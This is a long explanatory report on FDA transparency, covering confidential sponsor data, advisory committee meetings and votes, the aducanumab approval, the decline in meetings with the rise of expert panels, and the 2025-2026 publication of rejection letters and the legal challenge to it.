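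Outsiders can also lose access to information about uses that the FDA rejects. In 2001 the agency approved Pfizer's painkiller Bextra for three uses and refused it for a fourth, acute pain. Lurie and Zieve report that the FDA posted its reviews of all four uses, took them down after Pfizer complained, and reposted them months later without the material on acute pain. Meanwhile, researchers sponsored by Pfizer published an article that recommended Bextra for acute pain without mentioning the FDA's refusal. Sales rose by 60 percent in the next three months.

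Public Citizen sued for the full reviews in 2004, and the FDA released most of them. They showed a higher risk of serious blood clots in patients who took Bextra around heart bypass surgery, and the drug later left the market.

For devices, the main document is the summary of safety and effectiveness data, which typically describes the device and its approved use, possible adverse effects, the laboratory and clinical studies, and the reasons for approval. The action package law does not cover devices, so the FDA does not have to post its reviewers' assessments of the nerve stimulator. The public therefore learns what evidence supported the decision, but less about any disagreement over it.

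### What stays closed, and for how long

Even after approval, the FDA keeps manufacturing and quality control methods, quantitative formulas, and production and sales figures confidential for both drugs and devices. It can release production and sales figures only in a combined form that does not reveal an individual company's numbers. These protections have no end date, but they lapse if the information becomes public, or if the company abandons the product and the information is no longer a trade secret or otherwise confidential.

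The FDA keeps the full reports of a drug's trials and the tables of patient data confidential for years. Under a 1984 law, it must release the unpublished safety and effectiveness data on request once it approves the first generic copy, or once it could have approved one, unless there are extraordinary circumstances. Patents and other protections often delay generics for more than a decade, so patients may have been taking the migraine pill for ten years or more before anyone can demand the full evidence on it.

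The rule for biological products is more open on paper. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, all safety and effectiveness data on a biological product become available to the public as soon as the FDA licenses it, unless there are extraordinary circumstances. The FDA wrote this rule in 1974. Competitors had less to gain from seeing the data then, because there was no shortened approval process for copies of biological products until Congress created one in 2010.

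The right to request records also does not guarantee prompt access. Lurie and Zieve report that the FDA ended 2004 with 16,671 requests waiting and took a median of 325 days to process complex ones. Those figures are old, but staff must still check long documents for confidential material before releasing them, which is the basic cause of the delays.

### The case for protecting sponsor data

The main argument for secrecy is that it protects investment. Trials are expensive and most drugs fail, so companies may spend less on research if competitors can study everything they learn. A full application shows which doses the company tried, which patients responded and what it plans to study next, and patents may not protect this kind of knowledge.

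Critics reply that the law already rewards investment in other ways. Besides patents, a drug with a new active ingredient generally gets five years in which competitors cannot file for approval of a generic copy, or four if they challenge a patent. A new biological product gets twelve years before the FDA can approve a close copy. The experts in the Glucophage case also suggest that companies sometimes exaggerate the harm from disclosure. But a protocol for a safety study is less sensitive than a full application, so we cannot conclude from that case that releasing everything would be harmless.

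A related argument is that competitors could take advantage of the first company's work by copying its successful trials or using its data to seek approval for a similar product. The drug regulation guards against this by specifying that published summaries do not count as the full reports of investigations that an application needs, so a competitor cannot submit the FDA's summary of the migraine pill in place of its own trials. The full reports could give it a better chance of approval, particularly in a country where the first company has weaker protection. The concern is strongest for complete data on a product that is still earning money.

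The case for secrecy is much weaker for failures. If a drug injures people in a trial, a competitor that learns why can avoid giving a similar drug to other patients. The fialuridine court counted the competitor's savings as a reason for secrecy, but those savings could come from skipping trials that should never take place. A researcher quoted in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) called failures "first and foremost, sources of knowledge". A company that has paid for a failure may still object that its rivals learn from it for free.

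The third argument is that companies may be more willing to discuss problems candidly with reviewers if they know the conversation is private. In 2026 a lawyer quoted in *Expert*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), warned that publishing CRLs could hinder discussion between the FDA and sponsors. Reviewers may also write more freely if they do not expect the public to read their drafts.

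The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is weaker for trial evidence, because sponsors have to submit all their studies anyway. In the Glucophage case, the FDA claimed that disclosure would make it harder to obtain information, but the court found that the FDA had offered no support for this, not even from its own experience. Candour matters more in early meetings about trial design, where a company can choose how much to reveal and which questions to ask.

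Congress has already accepted some loss of privacy for reviewers. The published action package for every newly approved drug with a new active ingredient shows their disagreements, though they can withhold their names. If publication made reviewers more cautious, reviews written after 2007 should show it, but the 2019 change to integrated reviews would make the effect harder to measure.

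## What do advisory committee meetings let the public see and change?

An advisory committee meeting gives outsiders their best view of an application before the FDA decides. They can read a summary of the evidence, watch the company and the FDA's reviewers discuss it, and speak to the experts who advise the agency. The FDA usually decides as the committee recommends, but there is no good evidence that public speakers change the result. The FDA also largely chooses which products go to a committee. It held 50 drug meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and the number fell sharply again in 2025.

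### Which products go to a committee

Before approving a drug whose active ingredient it has never approved, the FDA must either send the drug to an advisory committee or explain in its decision letter why it did not. Congress added this requirement in 2007, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (2020). The explanation can be brief, and the public normally reads it only after the decision. Because the requirement concerns approvals, the FDA can apparently refuse a new drug without consulting a committee or explaining why it did not.

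Device companies have more say over whether a panel reviews their product. The FDA can send a premarket approval application to one of its 18 device panels on its own initiative, and it must do so if the company asks, unless a panel has already reviewed substantially the same information. Companies in a scientific dispute with the agency, including drug companies, can also request a panel's review, according to AgencyIQ's *What we heard at FDA's listening session on advisory committee processes*. Members of the public have no equivalent right to request a review.

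The FDA calls on committees mainly for important new types of drug and for difficult decisions, such as when patients badly want a product that may do little for them. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* also quotes a researcher who says committees often help settle disagreements among FDA staff.

### Who sits on the committee

Most advisory committee members are outside experts who serve terms of up to four years, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The two committees that review opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers, and may have a non-voting member from industry. Drug committees also usually include a patient representative. In April 2025 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said the agency would remove industry representatives wherever the law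 allowed.

The FDA also appoints temporary members for particular meetings. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that half of the 1,315 participants in 88 drug meetings were temporary. The agency therefore chooses many of the voters knowing which product they will judge.

Federal law generally bars committee members from taking part in matters that could affect their own finances or those of their close family. Before each meeting, members report their investments, grants, consulting work and other relevant ties. If FDA staff find a financial conflict, they can exclude the member. They can also seek a waiver on the grounds that the interest is too small to matter or that the committee needs the member's expertise. If the FDA grants a waiver, it must publish its reasons and the size and nature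 of the interest at least 15 days before the meeting.

A looser tie, such as a close relationship with someone at the company, may only make a member look partial. The FDA can authorise that member to take part but does not publish these authorisations. Its officials told GAO that government ethics rules generally prohibit publishing them.

GAO examined 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent 496 invitations to members for these meetings. Members stepped aside, by choice or because they had to, 15 times. The FDA granted seven of the unpublished authorisations and one waiver, to a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether these decisions were sound, because the FDA withdrew its guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress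 required such guidance.

### What the public can read beforehand

The FDA announces advisory committee meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The rule on these notices, reprinted by CustomsMobile, requires the agency to state how much time it has set aside for the public and to explain why if it gives less than 15 days' notice.

The company and the FDA's reviewers usually each write a briefing document for the committee. If the FDA sent the migraine pill from the previous section to a committee, the reviewers' document would normally discuss the failed trial that the company left out of its announcements. The FDA could publish that document before deciding on the drug, under the exception for summaries. The reviewers' document is the main thing the public gains from a meeting, and when the FDA later refuses a drug, it may be the only detailed account of the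 evidence that outsiders get.

The public has little time to use the meeting documents, which the FDA usually commits to posting no later than two business days beforehand. The FDA also opens a docket for written comments, but it typically passes on to the committee only those received by a deadline that is often about two weeks before the meeting. It asks speakers to register around the same time. People who want the committee to read their views therefore often have to write them before they can see the evidence, though the FDA itself can still consider later comments.

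### The hearing, the closed session and the vote

At the meeting, the company and the FDA present their analyses and the committee questions them. The rule in FindLaw's *Portions of advisory committee meetings* then guarantees an open public hearing at which "interested persons may present relevant information or views". The hearing usually lasts about an hour. According to the version of the rule on LegalFix, FDA staff decide how long each person may speak and can require people with similar interests to present together. The chair decides whether people who have not registered can speak.

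Speakers have few of the powers of a party to a trial. They can comment on or rebut what other participants have said, but they cannot cross-examine the company or the FDA. Committee members may question speakers, but speakers may question a member only with the member's permission, according to FindLaw's *Conduct of a hearing before an advisory committee*. The committee then discusses the product in public, and the audience can join in only if the chair agrees.

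The FDA can close part of an advisory committee meeting to protect trade secrets or confidential commercial information, among other reasons. Under the rule in CustomsMobile's *Determination to close portions of advisory committee meetings*, it cannot close a whole meeting, must keep the closed part as short as possible and must announce its reasons. If it can summarize the material without revealing anything confidential, it must present that summary in the open part of the meeting. Closed meetings on drugs seem to be very rare.

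Most meetings on a product end with a vote, usually on whether the product is safe, whether it works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Members then explain their votes. Robert Califf, who led the FDA under President Biden, wanted fewer votes, and some experts think that a yes or no hides the more useful discussion. But *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that 87 percent of 30 members consulted gave voting the highest rating for importance.

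The committee's vote does not bind the FDA. The drug law gives the agency 90 days to tell the people affected, chiefly the company, its decision or why it has not made one. The agency must also document the reasons for its decision, which the public can read in the action package if the FDA approves the drug.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) used the minutes of 409 drug meetings held from 2010 to 2021 and checked what the FDA did next. The agency acted in line with 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88 percent. The table gives their results for votes on new drugs.

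| Committee's vote | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.

The FDA eventually approved a third of the drugs that committees opposed, but it did not necessarily overrule its advisers each time. Those approvals came a median of 700 days after the vote, compared with 74 days for drugs that committees supported, and companies may have produced new evidence in between. The FDA seldom asked a committee to look at new evidence, and it held a second vote on only eight drugs. Committees had opposed six of them in the first vote but supported all eight in the second, and the FDA then approved them all.

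The FDA sometimes acted against clear advice. Committees voted to delay decisions on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib until trial results arrived, but the FDA approved both before it had those results.

Earlier researchers found more disagreement. One group found disagreement in 28 percent of decisions on new drugs from 1997 to 2006, and another in 22 percent of committee votes from 2008 to 2015. Chaudhry and colleagues found 15 percent for 2017 to 2021, counting ties as disagreement. The methods differ too much to establish a trend, and they also affect which side looks stricter. The 2008 to 2015 study followed each vote for a year and found that the FDA was more often the cautious side in disagreements. Daval and colleagues followed votes for longer and found that disagreements more often involved the FDA approving a drug its advisers had opposed.

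The FDA's frequent agreement with its advisory committees does not prove that they influence it. The agency may find its advisers persuasive, or they may reach the same conclusion its own staff would have reached. Daval and colleagues add a third possibility, that the FDA arranges meetings to favour the decision it wants. Its control over the questions and the temporary members makes this plausible, but their data can't distinguish between the three explanations.

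### Whether conflicts of interest change votes

Studies of older meetings suggest that some financial ties affect how committee members vote. Genevieve Kanter, a public policy professor at the University of Southern California, followed committee members for 15 years. According to AJMC, a journal on managed care, she found that members with a financial tie to the sponsor may be about 10 percentage points more likely to vote for its drug. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor or had an ownership stake, the likelihood of voting for the drug rose from 50 to 85 percent. Members who had done research for several competing companies voted no differently from members without ties.

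In a more recent study, *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug*, Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021) examined 476 votes at 34 meetings between 1998 and 2018 and found no association between conflicts of interest and votes. About a third of the votes before 2006 came from members with a conflict, compared with 6 to 10 percent in later periods. The sample was small, and the result for ties to the sponsor is consistent with anything from half the odds of a favourable vote to more than double.

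The consumer group CSPI (2024) told the FDA that its own study of the looser "appearance" conflicts at meetings from 2008 to 2014 also found no association, and acknowledged that the study had limited statistical power. These results may differ from the older ones partly because Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007. Congress removed the cap in 2012, but waivers have remained uncommon.

Less is known about the members who represent patients and consumers. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies that year. At 11 percent, the group received money from the company whose drug the committee was reviewing.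 The FDA's disclosure form covers such ties only under the heading "Other Involvements", and members often did not mention them at the meetings. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes.

### Whether public speakers change the outcome

Most people who speak at the public hearings want the FDA to approve the drug. Leah Rand, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, and her colleagues analysed 1,481 testimonies from 161 drug meetings between 2015 and 2023. Patients and their families gave 48 percent of the testimonies. According to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*, 82 percent of speakers supported approval. Among patients and relatives with experience of the drug, 99 percent did.

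Patients who left a trial because of side effects, or who did not benefit from the drug, probably have less reason to travel to a hearing. In Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025), Rand asked whether the meetings were missing these patients. The main opposition came from public health groups that do not focus on one disease, such as Public Citizen, and 72 percent of these groups' testimonies opposed approval.

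Money may also affect who attends. In Rand's study, 43 percent of speakers disclosed a conflict of interest, and the true share may be higher because the FDA encourages disclosure but does not require it. Most conflicts among patients and families were payments for travel. These payments may not be meant to influence testimony, since many patients could not otherwise afford to attend, but companies can choose which patients to fund.

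3D Communications' *Do Public Hearing Participants Influence Outcomes of FDA Advisory Committee Meetings?* comes closest to showing that speakers influence votes. The firm, which advises companies on these meetings, reviewed 193 meetings on new drugs and devices from 2007 to 2014 at which members of the public spoke. Committees voted for approval at 79 percent of the meetings where most speakers were in favour and at 50 percent of those where most were against. In a separate survey, 77 percent of current and former committee members said comments at a hearing could influence their vote.

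This does not show that the speakers influenced the votes. A drug that works well is likely to attract both enthusiastic patients and favourable votes, and the analysis did not account for the strength of the evidence. The same difficulty arises with flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, which one committee opposed in 2010 and a second supported in 2015. Between the two votes, its makers submitted more studies, and an industry-funded advocacy campaign pressed the FDA to approve it. We cannot tell from the votes alone which of these mattered.

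Rand has said her team cannot link speakers' testimony to committees' recommendations, or those recommendations to the FDA's actions, because the committees and the agency consider so much other evidence. She and her colleagues are interviewing committee members and former FDA staff about how they use testimony. Until there is better evidence, the strongest case for the hearing is that it puts objections and experiences on the public record before the FDA decides.

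### Aducanumab

The best-known dispute between the FDA and an advisory committee concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. Biogen then analysed the fuller data and found that patients on the high dose had declined slightly more slowly in one trial, but the other trial showed no benefit. It applied for approval based on these results.

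The advisory committee on aducanumab met on 6 November 2020. The FDA and Biogen had written a joint briefing document, which was unusual, and its main text was favourable to the drug. But the package also included a review by an FDA statistician who thought the evidence did not show that the drug worked. The committee voted on whether it was reasonable, given the other evidence, to treat the one successful trial as the primary evidence of effectiveness. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

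On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway. It used accelerated approval, which lets it rely on an indirect measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The measure was the reduction in amyloid, and the FDA had not asked the committee whether that was an adequate basis for approval. Sean Tunis, a former official at the FDA and at Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, told a conference that the agency saw a huge unmet need, with no new Alzheimer's drug in 17 years. On that view, the FDA and its advisers could read the evidence the same way and still disagree about how much uncertainty to accept.

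Three committee members resigned in protest. One was Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who had served since 2015 and later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. He is both a participant in the debate over committees and one of the main researchers on it.

In 2022 Medicare restricted coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and the staff of two House committees published a report criticizing the FDA's review, which they called "atypical". Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug, saying it wanted to spend the money elsewhere.

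The meeting did not prevent the approval, but it let anyone read the statistician's objections and the advisers' reasons seven months before the decision. Without it, the public would probably have learned of the disagreement only from the action package. That record made the approval harder to defend. The meeting's part in the drug's commercial failure is unclear, because Medicare also did its own review and the drug was expensive and hard to administer.

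### Fewer meetings

The FDA was already using committees less before the recent changes. Meetings on whether to approve new drugs fell most sharply, from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. Daval and colleagues counted 18 meetings of all kinds in 2021, though some reports give 8 as the total. An earlier study by Daval, Kesselheim and a colleague found that committees had reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6 percent of those approved in 2021.

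Nobody has established why the FDA holds fewer advisory committee meetings than it used to. Meetings take a lot of staff time, and the FDA may have become more selective about holding them or may rely more on its own reviewers. The pandemic may have disrupted some meetings, but the FDA could hold them online, and the decline began well before 2020.

The decline became much steeper under the second Trump administration. In February 2025 the FDA cancelled a meeting on flu vaccines, and in April its parent department dismissed most of the staff who knew how to run meetings. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reported 14 meetings in 2025, compared with 38 in 2024 and 29 in 2023. These figures cover the whole agency, including vaccines and devices, so they can't be read as a continuation of Daval's series. By Kanter's count, drug meetings alone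 fell by 72 percent.

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from having committees review individual drugs. He reportedly softened this later and left the agency that autumn. The FDA still held no committee meetings on drug applications between July 2025, when a committee reviewed a psychiatric drug, and 30 April 2026. Its vaccine advisers met twice during those nine months, to choose strains for seasonal vaccines.

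The FDA went against three of the seven committee votes on products in 2025, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved cancer drugs from UroGen and GSK after negative votes and rejected a drug from Seikagaku after a positive one. Jefferies found that the FDA went against 16 percent of votes from 2020 to 2024. Seven votes are too few to show that the FDA has changed how it treats advice.

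The April 2026 meeting considered two cancer drugs from AstraZeneca. BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* quoted a consultant who thought it too early to say that committee meetings had returned, because the agency's leadership was unstable and still sceptical of them. More meetings followed in July. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported that one committee narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, a cause important to health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., despite thin evidence of their benefits and safety.

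A week later, another committee voted 9 to 3 against deramiocel, a cell therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The next day, it voted 10 to 3 for a melanoma treatment that the FDA had twice rejected. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported these votes and another meeting planned for 16 September on the safety of products used in children.

Counting the vaccine meeting in March, these reports cover at least five days of committee meetings from January to July 2026. The number for the year is probably higher, because the press focuses on contested products. A reliable total would have to come from the FDA's own calendar, but these five days show that meetings on individual products have resumed.

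### Expert panels

While committees were meeting less, Makary began holding "expert panels" on subjects such as menopausal hormone therapy, antidepressants in pregnancy and food allergies. The speakers gave short individual presentations. According to an article by Daval and Kesselheim, summarised in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026), they did not vote or work through questions from the FDA, and the agency did not screen them for conflicts beforehand. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the National Center for Health Research, a think tank, attended the hormone panel in July 2025. She said the public had no opportunity to review the materials or comment, and that the FDA had filled the panel with people who agreed with Makary. In November 2025 the FDA said it would remove boxed warnings from hormone products, and Makary described the change as "based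 on" that panel.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires advance notice, open meetings and published documents when an agency takes advice from an outside committee. FDA officials told GAO that the Act does not cover the expert panels. A 1993 appeals court decision lends this position some support. It held that the Act applies when an agency asks people for advice "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". The FDA's description of the panels says that individual experts may offer recommendations. Under FDA rules, an open public conference is not an advisory committee meeting.

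Daval and Kesselheim call this a loophole. They argue that the panels look designed to give the FDA the credibility of a committee without the risk of unwelcome advice, and that a court might see them that way too. They point out that the law requires committees on new drugs to meet "regularly and at appropriate intervals", so the FDA could not abolish the committees. Kanter agrees that the panels are probably unlawful, but she doubts that anyone has enough to gain from suing, because a plaintiff who won might only force the agency to follow better procedures before reaching the same decision.

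### Are the meetings worth the cost?

The FDA's recent leaders have made a practical case against meetings on individual products. In March 2026 a senior official, speaking anonymously to reporters, called committees costly and slow, and said that members "do not do their homework" and that some might have conflicts of interest. Tidmarsh said committees took "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA". He wanted them to consider broader questions instead, such as which measures of muscle function a trial in Duchenne muscular dystrophy should use. He also thought publishing rejection letters made meetings on individual drugs redundant.

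His proposal for broader meetings has merit. A public discussion of how to measure success in Duchenne trials could help every company in the field before they spend money on the wrong studies. But it would not show whether the FDA applied the standard fairly to a particular drug. Rejection letters do not solve this problem either, because outsiders see them only after the FDA has decided.

Preparing for a meeting costs companies money, and the FDA has added to the expense. Sydnexis, which was developing eye drops for short-sightedness in children, told Lawrence that the FDA asked it in July 2025 to prepare for a September meeting. The company had spent millions of dollars on consultants and rehearsals by the time the agency cancelled the meeting in August. The FDA then rejected the drug. Several companies have publicly asked for meetings, which suggests that some would rather pay for a hearing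 than have FDA reviewers assess their product without one.

The objection about conflicts of interest is weaker, at least as an argument for expert panels. The FDA can already exclude a committee member who has a conflict, and it must publish any waiver it grants. The agency has not described a comparable process for the panels.

The main argument for the meetings is accountability. Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer division for many years and briefly led its drug centre, left in December 2025 because he believed politics had begun to interfere with scientific decisions. He argues that the risk of political influence makes public meetings more necessary. The review of the drug deramiocel shows what the meetings offer. In 2025 an FDA official cancelled the committee meeting on it, the agency rejected the drug, and the company and the FDA argued through published letters. When a committee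 finally met in 2026, it also opposed the drug. The FDA may have been right the first time, but patients had to wait a year to hear independent experts examine its reasoning.

A meeting can only do this if the committee members are independent. Three officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, a task that career staff used to handle. Zuckerman warned that meetings would have little point if the FDA had already made up its mind and chosen members who agreed with it. A vote on weak evidence, such as the narrow one on peptides, does not by itself prove that anyone chose the members for their views, though it may worry people who share her concern.

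The future of the meetings also depends on who is in charge. The drug centre had five directors in 2025. According to officials who spoke to Lawrence, the first two supported committees, Tidmarsh opposed them, Pazdur supported them and his successor was sceptical. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that the agency had another temporary head, and that some analysts expected it to have no permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term.

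## What happened when the FDA began publishing its rejection letters?

In July 2025 the FDA began publishing complete response letters (CRLs) in bulk, and two months later it extended the practice to drugs it had not approved. Investors and researchers welcomed the letters, but a drug company called the releases unlawful. Between April and November 2026 the FDA stopped publishing, resumed, and apparently stopped again. The FDA had not changed its confidentiality rules before it first began publishing the letters in bulk, which made the practice easier to challenge.

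### What companies left out

While the FDA kept CRLs secret, the public usually learned from a drug's maker why the agency had rejected the drug. Peter Lurie, who had by then moved from Public Citizen to the FDA, and five FDA colleagues checked how complete these accounts were. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), published in the medical journal BMJ, covered all 61 applications that received a first CRL from the FDA's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013.

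The researchers divided each letter, and any press release that followed it, into separate statements and sorted these by subject. They counted a statement in a letter as disclosed if the press release covered the same issue. The letters gave 687 reasons for not approving the drugs, and the companies' press releases left out 86 percent of them.

| What the FDA told the company | In the letters | Matched in press releases |
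|---|---|---|
| Reasons of all kinds | 687 reasons | 93 (14%) |
| Reasons concerning effectiveness | 191 reasons | 30 (16%) |
| Reasons concerning safety | 150 reasons | 22 (15%) |
| A new trial of safety or effectiveness was necessary | 32 letters | 19 (59%) |
| Death rates were higher among treated patients | 7 letters | 1 |

The 85 percent figure that FDA officials usually quote covers only the reasons concerning safety and effectiveness. For 24 of the 61 rejections, company press releases disclosed none of the FDA's reasons. Companies issued no release in 11 of these cases, and in the other 13 the release left the reasons out.

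Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, objected that the study did not consider which reasons were material, meaning important enough that investors needed to know them. They also pointed out that it was written by employees of an agency that wanted to publish the letters. The first objection weakens the headline figure, because the letters gave about 11 reasons each and nobody would expect a press release to list every one. The results on new trials and deaths are harder to dismiss. A company that needs another trial may be years from approval, and a higher death rate matters to patients even if it doesn't matter to shareholders. But only seven letters concerned deaths, too few to show how often companies hide such findings.

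Companies say even less when the FDA declines to file an application because it is incomplete. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that applicants disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters and 5 percent of the reasons in them.

### Earlier attempts to publish

In 2010 an FDA task force proposed that the agency publish each CRL at the time it was sent. Some companies objected that the letters contained confidential information. Bausch + Lomb warned that publication could reveal how it designed its trials, while GSK supported the proposal as long as the FDA protected information whose release would cause substantial harm. The FDA did not adopt the proposal. According to Gaffney (2015), in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*, Lurie and his colleagues thought that publishing the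 letters would probably require the FDA to change its regulations.

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, also considered publishing the letters and decided against it. He later wrote that the obstacle "was never industry objections; it was FDA resources", because staff would have had to remove confidential material from every letter. So the FDA knew of both a legal and a practical problem well before 2025.

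### The 2025 releases

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 CRLs for drugs it had since approved. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Will Share Rejection Letters Drugmakers Often Conceal* (2025) reported that many of the letters were already in an FDA database on available drugs. The new collection made them easier to find, but gave the public little information about drugs that had failed.

The larger change came on 4 September, when the FDA released 89 letters from 2024 and 2025 on pending or withdrawn applications. It also promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them, naming the companies but removing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It said publishing the letters would help developers avoid common mistakes, inform patients and doctors, and ensure that companies gave investors a full account.

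Makary, who was still commissioner, argued that a company owns its proprietary information but does not "own the thinking of the FDA reviewers". BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA's Real-Time CRL Disclosures* reported his argument and early doubts about how the agency was carrying out the policy. Rachel Turow, a lawyer who advises companies on FDA matters, called the redactions "somewhat inconsistent and haphazard". Later that September, the FDA still had not published a letter for any drug it had rejected since making its promise.

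The FDA did go on to release letters promptly. By April 2026 its collection held more than 300, including some on recent rejections. PharmaVoice reported that the letter rejecting Corcept Therapeutics' drug for Cushing's syndrome, a hormone disorder, differed from what the company had told investors.

A published letter gives only the FDA's side, however. Capricor, the maker of the Duchenne cell therapy deramiocel, said the agency had published the letter without warning the company and had misinterpreted the company's data.

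### The petition

On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling filed a citizen petition for an unnamed drug company, asking the FDA to stop publishing CRLs for unapproved products, or at least to consult companies first. Two lawyers who follow the agency summarised the legal arguments in *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026).

Covington's clearest argument was that the FDA had broken its own rule against revealing unapproved applications that were not already public. Covington found that at least 36 of 127 published letters on unapproved applications had revealed an application for the first time. According to Fierce Pharma's *FDA citizen petition calls on agency to tighten up CRL disclosure practices*, Covington also found at least 61 letters that disclosed a rejection the public had not known about. Another law firm's article, Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved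 drugs and biologics*, counted roughly two dozen previously undisclosed applications, possibly because the firm reviewed fewer letters. Even on the lower count, the FDA appears to have broken its own rule repeatedly, and a court could find this without deciding whether any company had suffered harm.

Covington also argued that the FDA had released confidential commercial information. By its count, the agency had left the substance of its objections unredacted in almost half of the letters. Covington identified four letters with detailed clinical criticisms that it considered highly sensitive. It did not accuse the FDA of revealing a trade secret, but it argued that revealing one would be an unconstitutional taking of property.

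Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that reverses a long-standing position generally has to acknowledge the change, explain it and consider the people who relied on the old position. Covington argued that the FDA had done none of this when it changed its policy. RAPS reported that Eva Temkin, a former FDA lawyer now at Arnold & Porter, made a similar case at an industry conference in June. According to BioSpace's *FDA posts new rejection letters days after confirming pause*, she said the agency was going to "force transparency" but "without transparent process".

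Covington objected on policy grounds that competitors could use a letter to avoid mistakes that another company had paid to discover. As evidence, it cited the FDA's own justification that the letters would help developers avoid "blind alleys". Covington also warned that a bleak letter could make a drug lose public and financial support, even if the company could fix the problems.

The learninghealthadam essay *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?* disputes the argument about competitors, on the grounds that the letters' usefulness does not come from revealing a company's private information. This is close to Makary's view and is often right. Other developers can learn about the FDA's standards from a warning that it will not accept a certain kind of comparison group. But reviewers often have to describe a trial to criticise it, and a rival could learn something from that description. Some letters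 can therefore be both useful to other developers and commercially sensitive, so someone has to decide line by line what to remove.

### Advance notice to companies

Covington's practical request was for a procedure that would let companies take part in those decisions. The FDA already uses one like it when someone requests a company's records under the Freedom of Information Act. According to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters* and Dickos and Butler, it would work as follows:

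1. The FDA tells the company that it intends to publish the letter.
2. The company has 10 days to object.
3. If the FDA decides to publish over the objection, it explains its reasons in writing.
4. The company has a few more days to ask a court to block publication.

If the FDA copied the periods it uses for records requests, the procedure would take about three weeks. During that time the company's press release might be the only public account of the rejection. That is a drawback, because share prices and patients' hopes respond to the first announcement, but it is small compared with keeping the letter secret indefinitely.

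Dickos and Butler thought the request was modest, but they did not accept Covington's claim that it would reduce the FDA's workload, because staff would still have to propose the redactions and then discuss them with the company. The two lawyers also noted that a company would have trouble hiding the existence of its application if it filed a public lawsuit.

Gabriela Lenarczyk, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, and her co-authors support publication and have proposed a similar step. A company would identify each proposed redaction by page and line and explain why the law protects the information, and the FDA would make the final decision. As Craven reported, they also want a deadline for publishing each letter, written standards for redaction, and a short neutral summary whenever redactions make a letter unreadable. They suggest starting with the most important applications because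 clearing the archive would take more staff.

Supporters of disclosure cite the European Medicines Agency as a model. It usually publishes an assessment or a plain question-and-answer document when it refuses a drug or a company withdraws an application. Many companies seek approval in both Europe and the United States, which makes it harder to argue that they could not tolerate any disclosure of a failed application. But the European documents are summaries, so they do not show that companies would accept the release of the regulator's actual letters.

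### Who benefited

The clearest praise came from investors. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, called the financial community's reaction "unanimously positive". In BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, she described a company that repeatedly said it did not understand why the FDA had rejected its drug. When she obtained the rejection letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency, she found that the FDA had been clear and consistent.

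Baral thought that companies had begun to say more about rejections now that the FDA could contradict them. Disc Medicine published its rejection letter in February 2026 when it announced that the FDA had rejected its rare-disease drug, and its chief executive praised the new standard. But Baral had seen no formal study of the effect, and companies willing to publish their letters may already have been more candid. Repeating the 2015 comparison with letters from after September 2025 would be a good test.

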